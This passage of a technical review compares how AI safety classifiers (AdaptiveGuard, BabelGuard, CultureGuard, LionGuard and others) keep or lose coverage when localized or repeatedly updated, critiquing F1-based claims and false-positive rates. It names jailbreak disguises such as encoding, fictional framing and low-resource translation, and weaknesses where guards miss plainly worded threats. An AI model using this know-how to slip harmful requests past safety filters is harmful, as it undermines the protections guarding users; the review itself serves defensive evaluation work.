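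Other localized guards don't show whether a safety classifier keeps its original coverage after localization, because they started as general language models. Dou and colleagues trained FinGuard from Qwen3-8B on about 496,000 examples and report that it preserved general safety capabilities. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained from a general model to cover ten languages, many of them Southeast Asian.

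Inan and colleagues published a baseline by category for the first version of Llama Guard. Its area under the precision-recall curve for prompts ranged across six categories from 0.692 for sexual content to 0.944 for regulated substances. But the Aegis-Guard comparison has no scores by category, and Chu and colleagues don't give any for Llama Guard 3, either before or after its training on Taiwanese prompts.

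## Experiments with repeated updates

A deployed guard usually needs more than one adaptation, because slang, scams and regulations keep changing. Each round of training can damage the original coverage and undo what the guard learned in earlier rounds, so a complete test would run every earlier test set after every update. Most published experiments, including the one that reports the least forgetting, run only some of these tests.

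### Ten attacks, about 50 examples each

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard that looks for unfamiliar attacks and then trains on them. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer service chatbot. The guard is a GPT-2 language model with 137 million parameters and an added classification layer. They first trained it on 12,233 unsafe and 6,905 safe prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset.

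The attacks are ten known ways of disguising a harmful request, for example by encoding it, placing it in a fictional scene or translating it. To spot them, the guard converts each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x), the average activations in its next-to-last layer. It then measures how far f(x) lies from the training prompts of each class:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

μ_c is the average of f(x) over the training prompts in class c, either safe or unsafe, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how those numbers normally vary together. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if the smaller of its two distances is above the 99th percentile for the training prompts. The guard picked out 992 of 1,050 disguised prompts this way. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it also picked out about 33 of 954 ordinary ones.

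For each attack, Yang and colleagues set aside 50 of the detected prompts for testing and trained the guard on the remaining 50 or so, one at a time, with LoRA. They returned to the original guard before each new attack. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38. Llama Guard 3, trained the same way, needed a median of four. To measure forgetting, they used the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

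| Update method | Disguised prompts detected, median | F1 on original prompts, median | F1 on original prompts, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% | 0.852 | 0.848 to 0.856 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 to 0.801 |

During the LoRA updates, F1 on the original prompts changed by no more than 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard forgets very little and that LoRA preserves old knowledge better than full fine-tuning.

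### What an F1 of 0.80 can hide

Every update example was unsafe, so a guard could classify them all correctly by flagging every prompt. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, such a guard would score 0.803 on these 954 prompts. A guard that flagged all 314 safe prompts and missed four unsafe ones would score exactly 0.800, the median for full fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues don't state which class is positive, and they publish no false positive rates after the updates. If they averaged the F1 scores of the two classes, a guard that flagged everything would score only 0.40, and 0.80 would be a respectable result. But the narrow range of scores suggests that the updated guards flag nearly everything. Ten copies of the guard, each trained on a different attack, fell from about 0.85 to within 0.001 of one another. That would happen if they all flagged nearly everything, but probably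 not if each had forgotten something different.

If full fine-tuning did collapse, the case for LoRA is stronger than Yang and colleagues make it, because LoRA avoided a complete failure and not just a 5-point loss. But F1 is weak evidence that the LoRA version treats safe prompts as well as before. With unsafe as the positive class, a score of 0.852 fits both a guard that flags 74% of the unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones, and a guard that flags every unsafe prompt and about 222 of the 314 safe ones. F1 can also stay steady while false alarms increase, since 100 extra false alarms and 74 extra detections would cancel out.

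Such scores occur in practice. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version of a commercial guard made by the Chinese company Sangfor had an F1 of 84.1% on role-play prompts but blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones.

The disguised test prompts are also all harmful, so a guard can score 100% by blocking every disguised prompt. One of the ten disguises is translation into Zulu, for which the guard trained on about 50 harmful Zulu requests and no harmless ones. It might now block a driver's question in Zulu about a toll invoice, and the published tests would not detect this.

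### Earlier attacks after later updates

Yang and colleagues also updated a single guard on all ten attacks in sequence, without resetting it. It detected every test prompt for every attack. When they stopped training on each attack once detection reached 95%, it detected 98% on average. They interpret this as evidence that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but they tested each attack only after its own update, which gives R(1, 1), R(2, 2) and so on up to R(10, 10) in the notation of backward transfer. Measuring forgetting requires R(10, 1) to R(10, 9), the scores on the first nine attacks after the tenth update.

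They give no score on the 954 original prompts after this sequence either. By then the guard had trained on nearly 500 unsafe prompts in a row, so any drift towards flagging everything would have been largest.

The detector that triggers updates reacts to unusual text, so it could easily miss a local scam in plain wording. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from the traffic of Sangfor's customers. The detector never reacted to two kinds of misinformation in ordinary language, so the guard never trained on them and ended with F1 scores of 18.8% and 70.1%. The detector did react to the other four threats, and once the guard was given the full set of training examples for them, including harmless ones, it scored between 86.4% and 94.5%.

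### Nine rounds of toxicity training

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a toxicity classifier on all its earlier material after the last update. They trained a small BERT model on nine sets of English comments, one after another. Each set disguised toxic wording in a different way, such as misspelling or added distractions, and had 2,584 comments for training and 1,294 for testing. They ran the training with the sets in four different orders and compared several continual learning methods with joint training, which uses all the data at once.

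| Method | Final accuracy, average of four orders | Range across orders |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 85.9% | 85.5% to 86.3% |
| Plain sequential training | 78.3% | 74.1% to 80.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 79.3% | 75.4% to 81.8% |
| Distillation on new texts | 72.3% | 65.4% to 76.6% |
| Gradient episodic memory | 81.0% | 80.2% to 82.0% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% | 85.7% to 87.6% |

Plain sequential training ended 7.6 points below joint training. Changing only the order of the sets shifted its result by more than 6 points, so a team that tries one order could badly misjudge how safe a method is. Average accuracy also rose and fell during training. It was 84.6% after the second set, 76.5% after the third, 79.7% after the seventh and 74.3% after the eighth.

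Elastic weight consolidation gained only 1 point over plain training. Gradient episodic memory, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method of storing examples and avoiding conflicting gradients, gained almost 3. Distillation made performance worse, probably because the old model's predictions on the new texts were often wrong. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on one kind of disguise, it did little better than chance on many of the others.

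ContiGuard, the paper's own method, even beat joint training, but unlike the other methods, it uses a large language model to explain what each disguised comment probably means. The classifier receives this explanation along with the comment. Final accuracy fell to 82.0% without the explanations and to 84.7% without replaying stored examples, so the explanations contributed more than replay did.

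### Labels that drop out

Forgetting can look far worse when each round adds new labels. Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, trained a BERT classifier to detect hate speech against five target groups, one group at a time, on three datasets. They tested replay with a store of 500 old examples, and an extended version that also replays copies of those examples with some words swapped for related ones from Wiktionary.

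To measure forgetting, they subtracted the model's score on each group after the final round from its highest score on that group, then averaged the differences. They did this for accuracy and for AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC measures how well the model's outputs separate the classes across thresholds, where 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

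| Measure | Replay | News comments | Twitter and Gab | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, % | None | 12.9 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| | 500 random examples | 64.2 | 15.5 | 25.7 |
| | With altered copies | 76.2 | 46.7 | 43.4 |
| Forgetting in accuracy, points | None | 77.3 | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| | 500 random examples | 17.3 | 30.7 | 35.4 |
| | With altered copies | 3.5 | 0.7 | 14.1 |
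| Forgetting in AUC, points | None | 32.9 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| | 500 random examples | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| | With altered copies | 2.3 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

The 77-point loss comes partly from how the labels are defined. Senarath and Purohit treat a hateful comment about religion and a hateful comment about gender as different classes, and the model has to name the right one. A model that gives only the newest group's labels scores zero on all the other groups, even if it still recognizes hateful comments.

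The Twitter and Gab results may not show any real forgetting, because without replay the model probably never learned to recognize the hate speech. The training sets had only 99 to 1,062 comments. The last group has three possible labels. If its test set is balanced, as its size suggests, a model that always gives the same one of those labels scores 33.3% on that group and zero on the other four. The average is 6.7%, which matches the published figure. Similar guessing on the four earlier groups would have scored 45.8% on average just after training on each. Those scores would then have fallen to zero, a drop close to the reported forgetting of 46.1 points.

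AUC is the better measure here because a guard's "safe" and "unsafe" labels stay the same in every round. On the news comments, replaying 500 examples cut forgetting in AUC from 32.9 points to 5.0. The altered copies helped further, but the knowledge in the dictionary may not be the reason. Swapping words at random gave a final accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 76.2% when a second model chose replacements by meaning. The copies may have helped mainly by giving the old examples more variety or more weight in training.

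Repeated updates are more likely to harm a guard's ability to name categories of harm than its verdicts, because new categories can displace old ones. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3Guard on five areas of harm in turn, from unauthorised actions by AI agents to non-violent misconduct. The guards got worse at naming the violated categories as they were trained on new areas. An alternative that uses separate small guards for each area declined less. It leaves the earlier guards frozen and retrains only a router, a model that chooses which guards should check a text. But the router trained on 20% of the data from every area, while the Qwen3Guard models apparently received no old examples, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of replaying old data.

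Training on all five areas together did not prevent Qwen3Guard from doing poorly on unfamiliar text either. The 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 91.3% on texts from the sources in its training data, but 36.9% on two sources that Mo and colleagues held out, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation prompts. Its accuracy on those two was 81.5%, because most of the texts are safe. After the same training, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.1% on the held-out sources. Mo and colleagues don't report how the original guards did on these sources under the new labels. Ming and colleagues measured 68.3% for the original Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's prompts, which suggests that the training caused a loss, but the two tests differ in their texts and labels.

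### Rules held back and added later

The BabelGuard experiment comes closest to simulating a regulatory update. Zhao and colleagues used two stages to train the larger version, which has 7 billion parameters and reads the safety rules as part of its input. They held back a random 10% of the rules and all their examples, and trained on the rest. They then trained on the held-back rules and about five old examples for each earlier rule.

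The tests used three kinds of text. Plain queries state the request fairly directly, while refined queries hide it in professional or bureaucratic language. The refined set also has harmless queries that mention the forbidden subject for a legitimate purpose. The third kind is borderline replies from an AI system. In every test below, the guard's input included the relevant rule.

| Text and measure | New rules, before update | New rules, after update | Old rules, after update |
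|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queries, F1 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plain queries, recall | 77% | 99% | 99% |
| Plain queries, false positive rate | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| Refined queries, F1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refined queries, recall | 72% | 96% | 97% |
| Refined queries, false positive rate | 4% | 18% | 19% |
| Replies, F1 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Replies, recall | 42% | 50% | 49% |

Zhao and colleagues present the similar scores for old and new rules as evidence of a stable update. The scores rule out a severe collapse on the old rules, since the guard still catches 97% to 99% of the unsafe queries. But the team reports no score for the old rules before the update, so nobody can calculate a loss. The old rules' false positive rate on refined queries might have been 19% all along, or it might have risen from 4%. The team had saved the guard from before the update and used it to test the new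 rules, so they could easily have tested the old rules on it too. They also report no version without replay, so we don't know how much the five examples per rule contributed.

For the new rules, the comparison is possible and shows more false alarms after the update. On refined queries, recall rose by 24 points, but the share of harmless queries that the guard blocked rose from 4% to 18%. F1 still rose because about half of the test queries are unsafe. If only 50 of 1,000 refined queries were unsafe, the guard would catch 36 of them and raise 38 false alarms before the update. Afterwards it would catch 48 and raise 171, and F1 would fall from 0.58 to 0.36. Everyday messages would cause fewer false alarms than these deliberately tricky queries, but the increase is a concern for any service whose users discuss regulated subjects.

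The guard could already apply many of the new rules before it had trained on them. Without the rule in its input, it caught 56% of the unsafe refined queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. Adding the rule's text raised recall to 72% and lowered the false positive rate to 4%, with no change to the weights. The new rules came from the same regulatory sources as the training rules, though, and Zhao and colleagues describe handling entirely new regulatory systems as an open problem.

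### Retraining from the beginning each time

Sangfor's developers avoid sequential training by restarting from the base language model for each update. Ming and colleagues describe six updates made between April and June 2026 to a 1.7-billion-parameter guard. For each new threat, language models wrote about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The developers kept every example that the current guard misjudged or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. They then trained the base model on everything kept from all the rounds.

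The easy examples were important. On requests for help with gambling, including them in training raised recall from 89.9% to 98.9% and lowered the false positive rate from 8.8% to 1.5%.

A new version could replace the old one only if its F1 on the new threat was at least 95% and its F1 on every earlier threat had fallen by no more than 5 points. Ming and colleagues publish the scores for each version, so readers can follow every threat to the end of the sequence.

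| Threat | F1 after its own update | F1 after the sixth update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Misinformation about territory | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 98.4% | 97.9% |

After six updates, backward transfer was about −0.25 points, which is very little. The final version matched or beat the original on six general safety tests, except for a drop of 0.2 points on OpenAI's prompts.

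The intermediate versions were less steady. The fourth update lowered F1 on OpenAI's prompts from 77.8% to 73.8%, and the fifth recovered most of the loss. The release rule covered only the newer threats, so it would have allowed a much larger drop on the general tests. It also compared each version with the one just before it, so the score on a threat from the first round could fall 5 points in each of five later rounds, 25 in all, without breaking the rule.

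Retraining on all the old data did not fully preserve performance on the earlier threats. In the fifth round, F1 on the four earlier threats was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than in the previous version. The developers then added a stage of reinforcement learning over all the accumulated data, which brought the scores back to within half a point of their previous level or above it. That stage penalized missed harms more heavily than false alarms, so it could have increased false positives. Ming and colleagues report the false positive rate for only two of the threats, and both rates were low, at 1.5% for gambling and 1.7% for role-play.

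Many teams can't copy this approach, because it requires the guard's original training data. It also depends on language models that can write good examples. Of the 15 threats that Sangfor handled this way over the two months, 14 passed the release rule. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the models wrote poor examples. After two failed attempts, the developers handed that threat to human specialists.

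## Training on several languages and policies together

Mixed training puts old and new languages, or old and new policies, into one training set, so no later stage can overwrite an earlier one. It can keep all of the old data, whereas replay usually keeps only a sample. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) compares an English-only guard with a nine-language guard built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Across eight English tests, the average F1 was 85.9% for the English-only guard and 86.7% for the nine-language one, so adding languages did not lower the average. However, the nine-language guard seems to raise many more false alarms on one of the tests.

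### How much weight a small local set receives

If training draws examples in proportion to the size of each dataset, a small local set barely registers. Suppose a team adds 1,000 local examples to a general collection of 386,661, the size of Nvidia's multilingual dataset. The local examples make up 0.26% of the mix. The team can give small datasets more weight by raising each size n to a power a between 0 and 1:

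share of dataset i = n_i^a / (sum of n_j^a over all the datasets)

With a = 1, the shares are proportional to size, and with a = 0 they are equal. With a = 0.5, the 1,000 local examples get 4.8% of the mix, and the guard trains on each of them about 20 times during one pass through the general data. With a = 0.3, they get 14%, and the guard trains on each one about 65 times, so it may memorize them.

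The alternative is to use a smaller amount of general data. For BabelGuard, Zhao and colleagues combined about 31,000 examples of their own with 25,000 from Nvidia's dataset and 25,000 from the training data of PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages. Their own examples made up 38% of the mix, compared with roughly 1.3% if they had used both outside datasets in full. In the outside data, they used two unsafe examples for every three safe ones.

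As with replay, a small random sample can miss rare harms. If a category had 500 examples in PolyGuard's full training set of 1.91 million, a sample of 25,000 would contain six or seven of them.

### One label for everyone, or a label for each policy

Combining policies can give similar texts opposite labels. Suppose an airline labels 1,000 promises of refunds "unsafe", while a general policy labels 9,000 similar messages "safe". If nothing in the input shows which policy applies, the usual training loss is lowest when the guard gives all of them a 0.1 probability of being unsafe, so it passes every promise of a refund, including the airline's. If the team gives the airline's examples ten times the weight, this probability rises to about 0.53, and the guard blocks such promises for everyone. No mixing ratio satisfies both policies, so the team has to choose one label or mark the policy in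 the input.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) chose one label in *PolyGuard*. (Their guard is unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark of platform policies.) Most of their data came from WildGuardMix, an English dataset, which they relabelled with the categories of Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each labelled the English texts, and the team settled disagreements using WildGuardMix's original safe/unsafe labels and a third model, Llama 3.1 405B. The third model was biased towards finding violations, so the final labels contain more of them. A team that merges a local policy with a general one in this way should check how its tie-breaker is biased, because the guard will learn the same bias.

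The team then copied each English label to the 16 translations of the text. *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish, points out this heavy use of machine translation and the automatic conversion of categories. Kumar and colleagues had people check 50 examples per language and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha between the majority verdicts on the English text and its translation was 0.94, so translation rarely changed the verdict. But alpha among the people themselves was only 0.46, because they often disagreed about what was harmful, which better translation cannot fix.

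The larger version of BabelGuard instead marks the policy in its input and output. Its training inputs contained zero, one or several rules. Its output has separate fields for whether the text is unsafe in general and whether it violates a supplied rule, so it could in principle label a refund promise as generally safe but against a rule. The smaller version receives no rules and outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so it can't distinguish between two policies.

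### How Nvidia built the CultureGuard data

Joshi and colleagues started from an English safety dataset and produced versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai without human labelling. The pipeline has four stages:

1. A language model separates texts tied to a particular culture from generic ones. A question about how to rob a house is generic, while a request for jokes about Jews is cultural.
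2. A second model rewrites the cultural texts for each target culture, still in English. For India, the request might become one for jokes about Sikhs. Four models then label the rewritten text, and the pipeline keeps it only if their majority label matches the original one.
3. Google Translate translates the texts into the target language.
4. The pipeline translates each text back into English and runs Nvidia's English-only guard on the original and the back-translation. It discards the text if the two verdicts differ, or if another model rates the translation below 3.5 out of 5.

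The team also generated about 10,000 English jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and translated those too. The whole dataset has 386,661 examples, including the test and validation sets.

The second stage avoids label conflicts by deleting the examples that cause them. If a remark is harmless in the United States but inflammatory in India, the four models should label the Indian version "unsafe", and the pipeline will then delete it because the label has changed. Such examples are among the most important for training a local guard. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline, which starts from English text, may also miss deep linguistic nuances and harms specific to one culture.

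### English scores with one language and with nine

Averaged over eight tests and up to nine languages, F1 rose from 64.2% for the English-only guard to 82.8% for a guard trained on the adapted translations. Jailbreak data and the quality filter raised it to 84.2%. Most of that gain is in languages the first guard had never trained on. The English columns of the detailed results give the comparison that matters for original coverage:

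| English test, F1 | English-only guard | Nine languages | Nine languages, jailbreak data and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard prompts | 86.3 | 86.8 | 86.5 |
| CultureGuard replies | 87.3 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| PolyGuard prompts | 82.7 | 84.8 | 83.9 |
| PolyGuard replies | 75.8 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| RTP-LX (toxic prompts) | 97.3 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| MultiJail | 93.5 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| XSafety | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
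| Aya Red-teaming | 89.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Average | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.7 |

The final guard's scores fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points on three of the eight tests. Its largest gain was 5 points on Aya Red-teaming, where every prompt is harmful, so flagging more prompts can only raise the score. Without that test, the average English gain shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.1.

XSafety is more worrying than its F1 suggests. Joshi and colleagues also report recall for this test, and precision follows from the two figures:

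precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

Recall in English rose from 70.1% to 80.7%, but precision fell from about 81% to 72%. For every 100 harmful prompts in the test, the English-only guard correctly flagged about 70 and wrongly flagged about 17 harmless prompts, while the final guard correctly flagged 81 and wrongly flagged 32. F1 rose by less than a point, but an operator could see nearly twice as many harmless messages blocked.

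The extra languages probably didn't cause this. Another version of the guard, trained on plain translations without cultural rewriting or jailbreak data, had an English recall of 70.8% and a precision of about 80%, almost the same as the English-only guard. Its average F1 across the eight English tests was also 85.9%. Precision then fell step by step as the team added rewritten texts, jailbreaks and the quality filter. This is good evidence that adding translations of the same examples, under the same policy, does little damage to English performance. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of adding local data with new content. The paper also gives no English results by harm category.

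Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each version on 17 languages. Averaging their four F1 scores gives:

| Training languages | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 2 (English, Hindi) | 74.6 |
| 4 (adding Arabic, Japanese) | 80.1 |
| 6 (adding Spanish, Chinese) | 79.7 |
| 9 (adding German, French, Thai) | 80.6 |
| 12 (adding Italian, Korean, Dutch) | 80.6 |

Going from four training languages to twelve added only half a point, even though all eight added languages were in the test set. Most of the benefit had evidently already transferred from the first four. The published averages don't separate out English. Its share of the data presumably fell from about a half to a twelfth as languages were added, so a small decline in English could have gone unnoticed.

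### PolyGuard's English and category scores

PolyGuard has no English-only version, so we can't measure how training on 17 languages affected its English performance. The closest available comparison is with Nvidia's guards. Joshi and colleagues' English figures for the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard average 86.4% over the same eight tests, which is between the averages for Nvidia's English-only and final guards. However, PolyGuard uses a different base model and was trained on much more data.

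In Kumar and colleagues' own English tests, the same version scored well above Llama Guard 3 on MultiJail (an F1 of 93.9% against 79.9%) and XSafety (72.1% against 60.8%), but below it on OpenAI's moderation prompts (74.4% against 78.7%). So a guard can be better on average across 17 languages and still do worse on an English test that an operator cares about.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how often a guard named exactly the right set of violated categories, across all 17 languages. PolyGuard did so for 80.9% of prompts and 86.7% of replies, compared with 72.0% and 87.2% for Llama Guard 3. They attribute PolyGuard's small deficit on replies to the fact that it tends to name several categories where Llama Guard 3 usually names one. These figures don't measure recall for a single category such as fraud.

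The mix of harm categories in training data depends heavily on the data's source. In the translated part of PolyGuard's data, the most common categories were non-violent crimes and hate, while sex crimes and sexual content were the most common in the 430,000 real conversations added to it. A local dataset will have its own bias, so adding it changes the balance of harms as well as languages.

### Thirteen languages standing in for a hundred

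In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a much smaller guard on 13 languages and relied on transfer to cover 100. To choose the 13, they translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages, averaged the activations of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, for each language, and sorted the languages into eight clusters by these averages. They picked one or two widely used languages from each cluster. They then translated Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset with about 30,000 training examples, into the 12 chosen languages other than English and trained XLM-R on all the versions together.

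The larger version, with 560 million parameters, had an average F1 over six tests of 86.3% in English and 84.7% across 11 languages it had never trained on. Bansal and Mishra did not train an English-only version for comparison. WalledGuard, an English-only guard of similar size with different training data, averaged 86.9% on the same English tests. The results cover only safe/unsafe verdicts, with no breakdown by category, although the training data had 12 main categories.

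Four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flags everything would score 100% on them. Such a guard would score 66.7% on JBB-Behaviors, where half the prompts are harmful. The smaller version of CREST scored 70.4% on JBB-Behaviors in English but 62.4% in Thai, which is lower than the score for flagging everything.

This matters for a controlled test of mixing that Bansal and Mishra ran. They trained one model on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, and tested each on six Indic and six East and Southeast Asian languages. They report that the combined model had the best average on both groups, 87.6% and 87.4%. Splitting the tests by whether they contain safe prompts changes the picture:

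| Test languages | Test prompts | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Chinese | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | All harmful (four tests) | 91.0 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Indic | Harmful and safe (two tests) | 76.8 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| East and Southeast Asian | All harmful (four tests) | 88.4 | 89.2 | 92.5 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Harmful and safe (two tests) | 78.3 | 79.2 | 77.0 |

The combined model did better on every test without safe prompts, but worse than the best single-language model on every test that included them. The most likely explanation is that it flagged more of both safe and unsafe prompts. Bansal and Mishra publish no false positive rates that could settle this, but based on these figures, I would not count the higher average as a benefit of mixing.

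Translated tests also overstate how well the guard handles local material. Cultural Kaleidoscope is a set of questions written around the norms of particular cultures, and Bansal and Mishra counted all of them as harmful. The larger CREST model had an F1 of 56.8% on this set, which means it flagged about 40% of the questions, since there were no safe examples to flag by mistake.

### BabelGuard with and without general safety data

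Zhao and colleagues trained both sizes of BabelGuard (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) twice, once on their own regulation-based data and once with the 50,000 outside examples added. The comparison shows how general data affect a guard's performance on local rules, whereas the usual worry about localization is how local data affect general coverage. The larger version was given the relevant rule in the tests on regulations.

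| Test and measure | Small, own data | Small, mixed | Large, own data | Large, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queries, recall | 96% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Plain queries, false positive rate | 11% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Refined queries, recall | 89% | 57% | 92% | 97% |
| Refined queries, false positive rate | 12% | 5% | 18% | 19% |
| Six public benchmarks, average F1 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

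The small guard became worse at telling safe queries from unsafe ones under the regulations. On plain queries, its recall fell while its false alarms rose, and a shift in the flagging threshold can't cause both. On refined queries, which hide a violation in professional language, its recall fell by 32 points. A stricter threshold might explain part of that drop, since false alarms on those queries also fell.

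On the public benchmarks alone, the mix looks like a success. Part of the gain in the average comes from two of its eight scores, which use the test set that accompanies Nvidia's training data. The small guard rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and from 0.73 to 0.87 on those. It also improved from 0.68 to 0.81 on a test of mixed-language prompts that wasn't a source of the added data, so the outside examples taught it something general.

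The large guard may have avoided this loss because its size let it learn both kinds of data, or because the rules it read during training kept the policies apart. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a small guard with rules or a large one without them, so their results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of rules. Having the rule in its input during the test isn't the main reason, because the mixed version still caught 92% of unsafe refined queries without any rule. A team with a small guard should at least retest it on the local rules after adding general data.

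### Policy data added to an existing guard

CultureGuard, PolyGuard, CREST and BabelGuard all started as general language models, and their developers trained them on tens of thousands to millions of examples. Their results, like FinGuard's, can't show what happens when a team trains a finished guard on a few hundred local examples, even if the team mixes in old training data.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started from an existing safety classifier, the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 600 million parameters. They took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and as logs of AI agents at work. Together with the original prompts and replies, this gave 8,482 examples. They added two losses to the usual classification loss. One makes the classifier's internal representations of different versions of the same case more similar,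 and the other penalizes misplaced confidence.

After full fine-tuning, F1 on eight ordinary prompt and reply tests fell by an average of 0.35 points. The largest drop was 1.0 point, on Aegis 2.0 prompts. Six of the tests come from the same four datasets as the training cases, so the original prompts and replies probably acted as replay. F1 fell by 0.7 points on one of the two remaining tests and rose by 0.1 on the other. These results are encouraging for teams with small datasets, but the training introduced new formats under broadly the same idea of harm. A new language or a policy that reverses old verdicts could interfere much more with what the classifier had already learned. The scores also aren't broken down by category.

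UniGuard's developers then added policy data, based on the training half of PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent's actions violate a written policy.

| Test, F1 | Original Qwen3Guard | UniGuard | UniGuard with policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.26 | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench (custom rules for conversations) | 56.67 | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench (safety of agents' actions) | 9.83 | 66.40 | 66.54 |

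The policy data raised the score on PolicyGuardBench by 5.5 points and the scores on the other two tests by less than half a point. Pham and colleagues point out that the added policies came from the same domain as the PolicyGuardBench test. DynaBench, the test built for DynaGuard, also depends on written rules, but the score on it hardly changed. The guard therefore seems to have learned more about the added policies than about following policies in general.

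Scores on the other two tests didn't fall, but both tests measure skills that the original Qwen3Guard mostly lacked, so they don't check whether it kept its original coverage. The eight prompt and reply tests would be the right check, but the published retention scores cover only the version without the added policy data.

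## Case reports of classifiers built for one country

National projects localize classifiers under realistic conditions, with native speakers, local forums and sometimes a live service that will use the result. Most of them train a new classifier and compare it with existing guards, mainly on local tests. A Polish project is one of the few to retest an adapted guard in English, and it found that Llama Guard 3's English score held up after training on Polish text. Singapore's government has published the most detailed account of building a local classifier, covering two generations of a system called LionGuard.

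### LionGuard's frozen encoder and trained head

LionGuard's developers train a small head on top of a frozen encoder instead of fine-tuning a language model. The encoder turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the head uses the embedding to classify the text. For the first version, Foo and Khoo combined an open encoder called BGE Large with ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights. Three language models labelled the 138,000 Singlish texts, and the safe/unsafe classifier used only the 99,597 on which all three agreed.

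To check these labels, three paid workers who understood Singlish labelled each of 11,997 texts. All three gave the same safe/unsafe verdict on only 52.9% of them. When the workers and the models were each unanimous, the two groups agreed 94.1% of the time. This suggests the labels are reliable for clear cases, but a classifier head trained only on texts with unanimous labels is trained on few borderline cases.

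*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with a larger OpenAI encoder and a small neural network as the head. The head has separate outputs for six harm categories (hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct) and one for the overall verdict. It retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. The team compared six language models with six human annotators, picked the three that matched the people best, and again kept only the texts those three agreed on. The final training set had 26,207 texts: 20,333 local comments, 2,098 local comments rewritten as chatbot requests, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets.

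Freezing the encoder preserves its representation of English, but the head can still misclassify English text because it is trained only on the new data. Freezing also allows an old head to run on the same embeddings as the new one. The encoder processes about 250 tokens per second and the head about 15,000, so a second head would add less than 2% to the processing time.

This works only while both heads share an encoder, and GovTech, the agency behind LionGuard, has already changed its encoder. According to GovTech's LionGuard page, version 2.1 uses Google's Gemini embeddings and a "lite" version uses a smaller Google encoder. GovTech last updated all three models in its *LionGuard 2* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2025. A new encoder produces different numbers for every text, so the head must be retrained from scratch and any earlier verdict may change.

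### What local and English data each contributed

Training the same architecture on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English data alone and 81.5% for both together. Tan and colleagues conclude that local data contributed most. They don't state which tests the averages cover, but 13 of the paper's 17 tests are Singaporean, so an average over all 17 would favour local data. The final training set also has only about a sixth as much English data as local data. They don't report how the version trained only on local comments did on English tests, so the comparison can't show whether the 3,776 English texts protected performance in English.

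Another experiment suggests that the English data mattered more than the 1.2-point difference implies. The team trained several versions and tested them in Tamil:

| Training data | RabakBench, F1 | SGHateCheck, F1 | SGToxicGuard, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final mix (85% Singlish, 15% English) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish, with Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
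| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

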